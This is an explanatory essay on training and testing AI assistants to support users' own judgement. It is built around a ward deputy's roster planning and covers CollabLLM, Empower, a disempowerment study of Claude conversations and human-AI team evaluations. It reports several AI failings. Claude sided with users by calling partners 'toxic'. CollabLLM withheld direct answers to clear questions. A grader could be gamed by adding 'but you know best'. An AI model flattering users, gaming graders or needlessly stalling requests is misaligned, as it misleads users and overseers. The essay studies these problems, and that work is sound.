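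Robbins is right about the mathematics, but her objection counts more against total collapse than against decline. Like the steady supply of knowledge from AI that Acemoglu and colleagues consider, a steady supply from older experts would remove the point of total collapse. But by the same result, general knowledge could still settle at a low level, and better AI would still lower it.

The supply of experts also depends on how novices learn. Today's senior nurses learned by handling difficult cases when they were young. If their successors leave those cases to AI, fewer of the senior nurses in thirty years may have much to teach. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a model by Enrique Ide in which automating entry-level work reduces the tacit knowledge that passes from experts to novices.

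Robbins proposes paid posts for senior practitioners, who would check AI output in their field over long periods and have the authority to change standards and training data. She prefers this to making AI worse so that people have to practise, which she compares to spoiling the food supply to make children forage. Such posts could preserve what experienced people know now. A hospital would also need to let people like the deputy plan some difficult weeks themselves, so that it has suitable candidates for these posts later.

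## Training and testing a model to support its user's judgement

If the ward manager's deputy asks an AI assistant for help planning a difficult week and it plans the week for him, he will learn little from the task. The assistant's response depends partly on the product's instructions and partly on which replies the developer rewarded in training.

### Two replies to the same request

Suppose the deputy has told a language-model assistant that he will take over the manager's job next year and wants to get better at planning. The ward next door asks to borrow a nurse on Friday night. He types, "Who should I send? Write the reply for me."

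One assistant answers that Maria should go because she has worked the fewest hours this month. It adds a friendly message confirming this, which he could send within ten seconds.

Another assistant replies, "You have five nurses on Friday and are forecast to need four, so you can probably spare one. I don't know how the patients are today. Is there anyone you need to keep? If not, you could choose Maria, who has the fewest hours this month. Asking for a volunteer would take longer but might seem fairer. Whom would you choose, and why? I'll check your choice against the rest of the week before I draft the message."

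The second assistant asks for facts that only he has and says what information it lacks. It leaves him to choose between keeping hours even and asking for a volunteer, because the right answer depends on the ward's priorities. It also asks him to try first, since he has said he wants to learn. This takes more of his time. If a patient had just collapsed, the first assistant's reply would be better, provided it warned him that it had no information about the patients.

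Some evidence suggests that the AI's role matters. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes research by Chen and Chan on creative work. Some people used a language model as a ghostwriter, which produced most of the content, and others used it as a sounding board, which commented on content they had produced themselves. The sounding board helped non-experts produce work closer in quality to that of experts. The ghostwriter made experts' work worse, because they anchored on its draft.

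Developers describe how they want their models to behave in documents such as Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models and OpenAI's Model Spec. Sharma, McCain and colleagues note in *Who's in Charge?* (2026) that developers now often generate training examples from such documents, although people's ratings still play a central part. A general rule about respecting autonomy cannot settle whether this deputy would later be glad that the assistant wrote his message. The model has to judge that from a few lines of text, though he made this unusually easy by saying that he wanted to learn.

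### Why immediate approval can reward taking over

Developers who train a model on ratings usually ask people which of two replies is better and train a *preference model* to predict their answers. They then train the assistant to produce replies that the preference model scores highly. Sharma and colleagues point out that most of this data records what people prefer in the short term. To someone who has just read both replies, the deputy's finished message looks more helpful than a set of questions. If Maria turns out to be the only nurse on Friday who speaks a certain patient's language, the deputy will find out long after he has rated the reply.

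*CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from programming. A user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies it immediately, but the code also converts everything to lower case and removes common words, which the user didn't request. The other reply asks about the user's preferences before writing any code. A language model that judged immediate helpfulness rated the first reply higher, as it looked more complete. A check for correct code gave both replies zero, because the first was wrong and the second had no code yet.

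The feedback loop Mitchell and colleagues described depended on tired users, but even an attentive rater can't foresee the corrections a reply will make necessary.

*On joining humans&*, an essay by a researcher at the start-up humans&, argues that developers should train AI towards longer-term goals that people would choose on reflection, such as still feeling good about an interaction days later. The essay accepts that this is much harder. By then, many other things will have affected how the deputy feels, so a developer would struggle to trace his opinion to one reply.

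### Rewarding the effect on the whole conversation

Wu and colleagues' method, CollabLLM, scores a reply by what happens after it. First, the assistant writes a possible reply. A second language model then plays the user, with a goal that the assistant can't see, such as an article it wants to end up with. The two continue the conversation for a few turns. The researchers run several such continuations, score each conversation and take the average:

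reward for a reply = average of (task success − length penalty + engagement)

Task success might mean the final code passes its tests. The length penalty rises with the amount of text the user has to read and write, up to a maximum of 1. Another language model rates engagement from 0 to 1. Training then makes high-reward replies more likely.

Suppose the message about Maria leads to a string of corrections, with an average success of 0.5, a penalty of 0.6 and engagement of 0.3, for a reward of 0.2. If the questions lead to a success of 0.9, a penalty of 0.4 and engagement of 0.7, their reward is 1.2, even though they gave the deputy nothing he could use at first. In the programming example, the question also received a much higher reward than the hasty code when the reward was calculated by looking two or three turns ahead.

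Wu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from 2024, in this way. They compared it with the original model and with the same model prompted to ask questions. The table shows results with simulated users for one of the trained versions.

| | Original model | Prompted to ask questions | CollabLLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of document to the target article (out of 100) | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
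| Code that passed its tests | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| Mathematics problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |

The researchers report an average improvement of 18.5% over the better alternative. In absolute terms, the gains are about two to four points, and the trained model still failed most of the coding and mathematics problems. Engagement rose by much more, but the model's training also included a score for engagement.

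In a further test with both clear and ambiguous questions, CollabLLM asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, compared with 16% for the original model. However, it also failed to answer 28% of the clear questions directly, compared with 10% for the original. The training made the model more likely to ask for clarification, but only partly improved how well it distinguished questions that needed clarification from those that didn't.

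Wu and colleagues then had 201 people, recruited online, write a blog post, a story or a personal statement with one of the three assistants. Satisfaction was 17.6% higher with CollabLLM than with the other assistants. People also took 10.4% less time with it than with the original model, and 15.6% less than with the one prompted to ask questions, which often asked unnecessary ones. Well-chosen questions can therefore save time overall. One participant said the assistant made them think of things they hadn't considered, while another complained of having to repeat information. Participants rated their own documents, so the study doesn't show that other readers would have found them better.

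The simulated users always had a definite goal for the assistant to discover. Ward staff who haven't decided how to share weekend shifts don't yet have such a goal, and an assistant trained on these simulations has had little practice at helping people form one. The reward also doesn't depend on whether the user learned anything.

### Writing the obvious part and then stopping

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) note that coding assistants often start well but then write functions the programmer didn't want. Their method, Empower, trains an assistant to write the predictable part and stop when the programmer has a decision to make. It doesn't rely on asking questions, which would interrupt the programmer.

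The method uses a mathematical idea of *empowerment*, which measures how much a person's actions influence what happens next. For someone writing a program, Ellis and colleagues define it as

empowerment = I(next word; later text | text so far)

*I* stands for mutual information, which here means how much the next word (strictly, the next word fragment) reveals about the text that follows. A word that is easy to guess reveals little, so the assistant may as well type it. Mutual information is hard to calculate, but it cannot exceed the uncertainty about the next word, so the researchers use that uncertainty as an approximate upper limit.

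The training method takes a finished program, cuts it at a random point and uses a language model to estimate how likely each following word was. It multiplies these probabilities and keeps the longest stretch whose combined probability stays above a threshold. Suppose the next four words had probabilities of 99%, 97%, 95% and 40%. The combined probability is 91% after three words and 36% after four. With a threshold of 80%, the assistant learns to write the first three words and leave the fourth to the programmer. The finished program supplies the example, so nobody has to rate anything.

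A predictable word may still matter. If the same senior nurse has worked every Thursday night for a year, an assistant trained like this on rosters would fill in that name automatically. In the week when the nurse's father is dying, that is the entry the manager most needs to decide for herself. A word can also be hard to predict but unimportant. A programmer can name a variable in dozens of ways, but the choice hardly affects the rest of the program. Ellis and colleagues acknowledge that their approximation is rough but find that it works well in practice.

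The researchers first tested Empower with a language model playing the programmer on 554 competition problems. The simulated programmer's success rate was on average 192% higher, or nearly three times as high, with Empower than with an assistant that had learned from the same programs without the stopping rule. Empower also did best on a measure that gave less credit for a correct program if the programmer had to read or write more. This measure counted writing one word as equal to reading five.

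Eighteen people then tried a Python problem, first alone and then with each of two assistants in random order. One was Empower, with a looser threshold that let it write more before stopping. The other was the original model, limited to short suggestions.

| | Empower | Original model |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions per person | about 208 | about 333 |
| Average length in characters | 43.6 | 82.2 |
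| Suggestions accepted | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.6 | 12.9 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use Empower. If people had no preference, a result at least this strongly in its favour would occur by chance about 1.5% of the time. Its suggestions were also shorter and less frequent, so some participants may have preferred it because it interrupted them less. Participants rejected more than nine in ten suggestions from either assistant. These measures cover what people liked and kept, and don't show whether they wrote better programs or understood them better.

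### Disempowerment in real conversations

Both methods aim to prevent a model from taking over. Sharma and colleagues tried to find out how often something similar happens in practice by analysing 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

The study defines a conversation as disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less in line with their values. A researcher reading a single conversation usually can't tell what the person's values are, so the study mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, meaning that the conversation was of a kind that could have these effects. Claude models rated the conversations. Anthropic gives the rates for severe cases in its summary.

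| What the AI could distort | Example of a severe case | Frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | The user trusts only the AI's moral guidance | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | The user hands over decisions in many areas of life | 1 in 6,000 |

Mild cases of each kind were much more common, appearing in between one in 70 and one in 50 conversations. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

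The ratings are approximate. In a check against human raters, Claude's rating was within one level of theirs more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and that figure could include cases Claude rated "severe" and humans rated "moderate". The study also covers only one company's consumer product.

Many of these conversations involved local knowledge. When an AI risked distorting a user's beliefs, those beliefs were most often about what another person thought or felt, and the AI had usually agreed too readily with the user. In the most serious cases, Claude told users that their partner was "manipulative" or "toxic" after hearing one side of a quarrel from someone with years of experience of the partner. Claude would have made better use of what the user knew if it had pointed this out and asked what the partner might say.

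Signs of actual harm were rarer. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted false beliefs, and in 0.018% they appeared to have taken actions that went against their values. Some regretted sending a message that Claude had written, and said things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because a user who regrets a message may never come back to tell Claude.

The researchers also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential got a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when users showed signs of having acted against their values or adopted judgements that weren't their own. It stayed above average when they had come to believe something false, presumably because they still believed it.

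This fits the worry about training on immediate approval, but it isn't proof. People who rate conversations may differ from those who don't, and nobody knows how the raters would have scored a more careful reply. Sharma and colleagues accept that the ratings could also reflect a real wish to defer.

They then tested whether a preference model trained to reward helpful, honest and harmless replies would also steer an assistant towards disempowering ones. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model's scores to choose among them. This did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The preference model therefore seems a less harmful guide than raw thumbs up, but it didn't correct the problem.

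Training a preference model to favour empowering replies would require a reliable way to recognise them. The grader in this test sometimes gave a reply credit for adding a phrase such as "but you know best" to otherwise identical advice. A model trained against that grader could learn to add the phrase while still making the user's decisions.

### Testing the model's conduct

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) uses simulated users to test six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own lives. In its test of encouraging learning, a simulated student asks for help understanding a topic, such as why a statistical model can fit its data too closely, without being told the answer. The assistant scores well if it explains what the student needs to know first and gives useful help without solving the problem.

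This test is easy to repeat for every new model, and an assistant that gives away the answer has clearly failed. But the simulated student's messages specify the kind of help to give, so the test doesn't show whether the assistant would detect that a student wants to learn when the student hasn't said so. It also scores the assistant's reply rather than what a student learned from it. GPT Tutor in the Turkish school experiment might have done well on such a test, but students who used it did no better in the exam than those with textbooks.

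### Testing people and AI together

The best-known measure of AI progress is the *time horizon* tracked by METR, a research organisation. It is the length of software task that a model can complete on its own with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Thinking Machines expects the time horizon to keep rising but objects that it doesn't measure what people and AI can do together.

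A time horizon is still useful, especially to anyone deciding how long an agent can work unsupervised. Kulveit and colleagues want to keep testing AI on its own, but also to test people working with it. They argue that developers improve what benchmarks measure, and that current benchmarks mostly reward confident, final answers. They cite research by Bansal and colleagues in which a more accurate AI could make a team perform worse, because people found it harder to predict when the AI would be wrong. Amin and colleagues' model of overlapping knowledge points to a similar problem.

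Haupt and Brynjolfsson proposed *centaur evaluations*, in which people and AI solve tasks jointly. According to *UpBench* (2025), they argue that such tests could measure how much an AI augments people. According to Kulveit and colleagues, they also suggested recruiting online workers, running randomised trials to find out what each change to a team contributes, and keeping permanent leaderboards.

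A hospital could run a small version of this test by having some managers plan a set of past weeks alone, others plan them with the program, and the program plan them by itself. It would need all three groups because, if it tested only the teams, a program that did all the planning while the manager watched could score highest. Kulveit and colleagues therefore want to measure effects on the person as well, including what they learn, whether they rely on the AI at the right times and whether they feel in control. To check what the managers had learned, the hospital could ask them a month later to plan another week without the program.

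*CentaurEval* (2025) makes this three-way comparison for programming. Of its 15 most successful participants, 12 said they relied on the AI strategically for high-level help, and experts who read the logs found that strong performers had worked out better approaches with the AI. As in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the people who used AI well may have been more able to begin with.

Tests with people are slow and expensive. Researchers need ethical approval and enough participants that a good score doesn't just reflect a few talented people. By the time they publish, the model may be out of date, as GPT-4o was when the Kenyan patient trial appeared. Researchers who study how people use computers have good methods for measuring trust and mental effort, but these rely on surveys, trained observers or asking people to think aloud. Kulveit and colleagues say that such methods don't scale to a leaderboard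 with hundreds of remote, often anonymous entries.

Some researchers propose running quick tests of the AI alone on every version, using simulated users at the next stage, and involving real people only when a system is close to release or a new field needs a baseline. They hope shared testing platforms will cut costs, and point to the existing market for recruiting patients for clinical trials.

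They warn that simulated users probably show too little bias, tiredness and emotion. A more basic fault, for decisions that depend on local knowledge, is that a simulated user has only the facts somebody wrote into its instructions. A simulated ward manager can mention the dying father if the tester thought of him, but it can't draw on having watched the newly qualified nurse at work. Thinking Machines concludes that a laboratory alone can't measure joint performance, and that each organisation has to judge whether AI improves its own work.

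### When people just want the job done

Users often have good reason to want only an answer. Sharma and colleagues say that losing a skill isn't disempowering in itself, and give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS. On their definition, the loss is disempowering only if the person needed the skill to see the world accurately, judge it by their own values or act on those values. The deputy may never need to know how to format a spreadsheet, so the assistant should simply format it.

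Whether a question is worth asking depends on how likely a guess is to be wrong and how much trouble a wrong guess would cause. Suppose the deputy takes 30 seconds to answer a question and loses ten minutes when the assistant guesses wrong. If the assistant would guess wrong 10% of the time, he would lose a minute per guess on average, so it should ask. If it would guess wrong 2% of the time, he would lose only 12 seconds on average, so asking would waste his time. But an assistant with no hint that a fact is missing will underestimate how often it is wrong.

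Withholding help so that someone builds a skill is harder to justify. Teachers could reasonably do it in the Turkish experiment, because teaching students is their job. An assistant that refuses an adult's direct request because struggling would be good for him is making a judgement about how he should live. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if it is meant to help. By that standard, a model trained to make people independent could disempower them in much the same way as one that makes their decisions for them.

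However, giving the answer every time affects people too, and they may not notice. As with the students who used GPT Base, the deputy's satisfaction with his assistant is weak evidence that he is still learning. He may want to go home on time, but the patients also have an interest in his skill, because they need someone who can staff the ward when the program fails.

The assistant could tell him once that he has asked for the full answer five weeks in a row and offer to let him try the next one first. If he declines, it should give the answer. The hospital can require practice as part of his training, which is more open than having the assistant withhold help without telling him. In an emergency, the assistant should help at once and leave teaching until later. Sharma and colleagues likewise say that immediate safety should come before empowerment when a user is in acute crisis.

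Even a direct request can be hard to interpret, because almost anyone would ask for the finished roster at the end of a twelve-hour shift. The deputy could instead decide at the start of the month which weeks he wants to plan himself, and have the assistant remind him when those weeks come.
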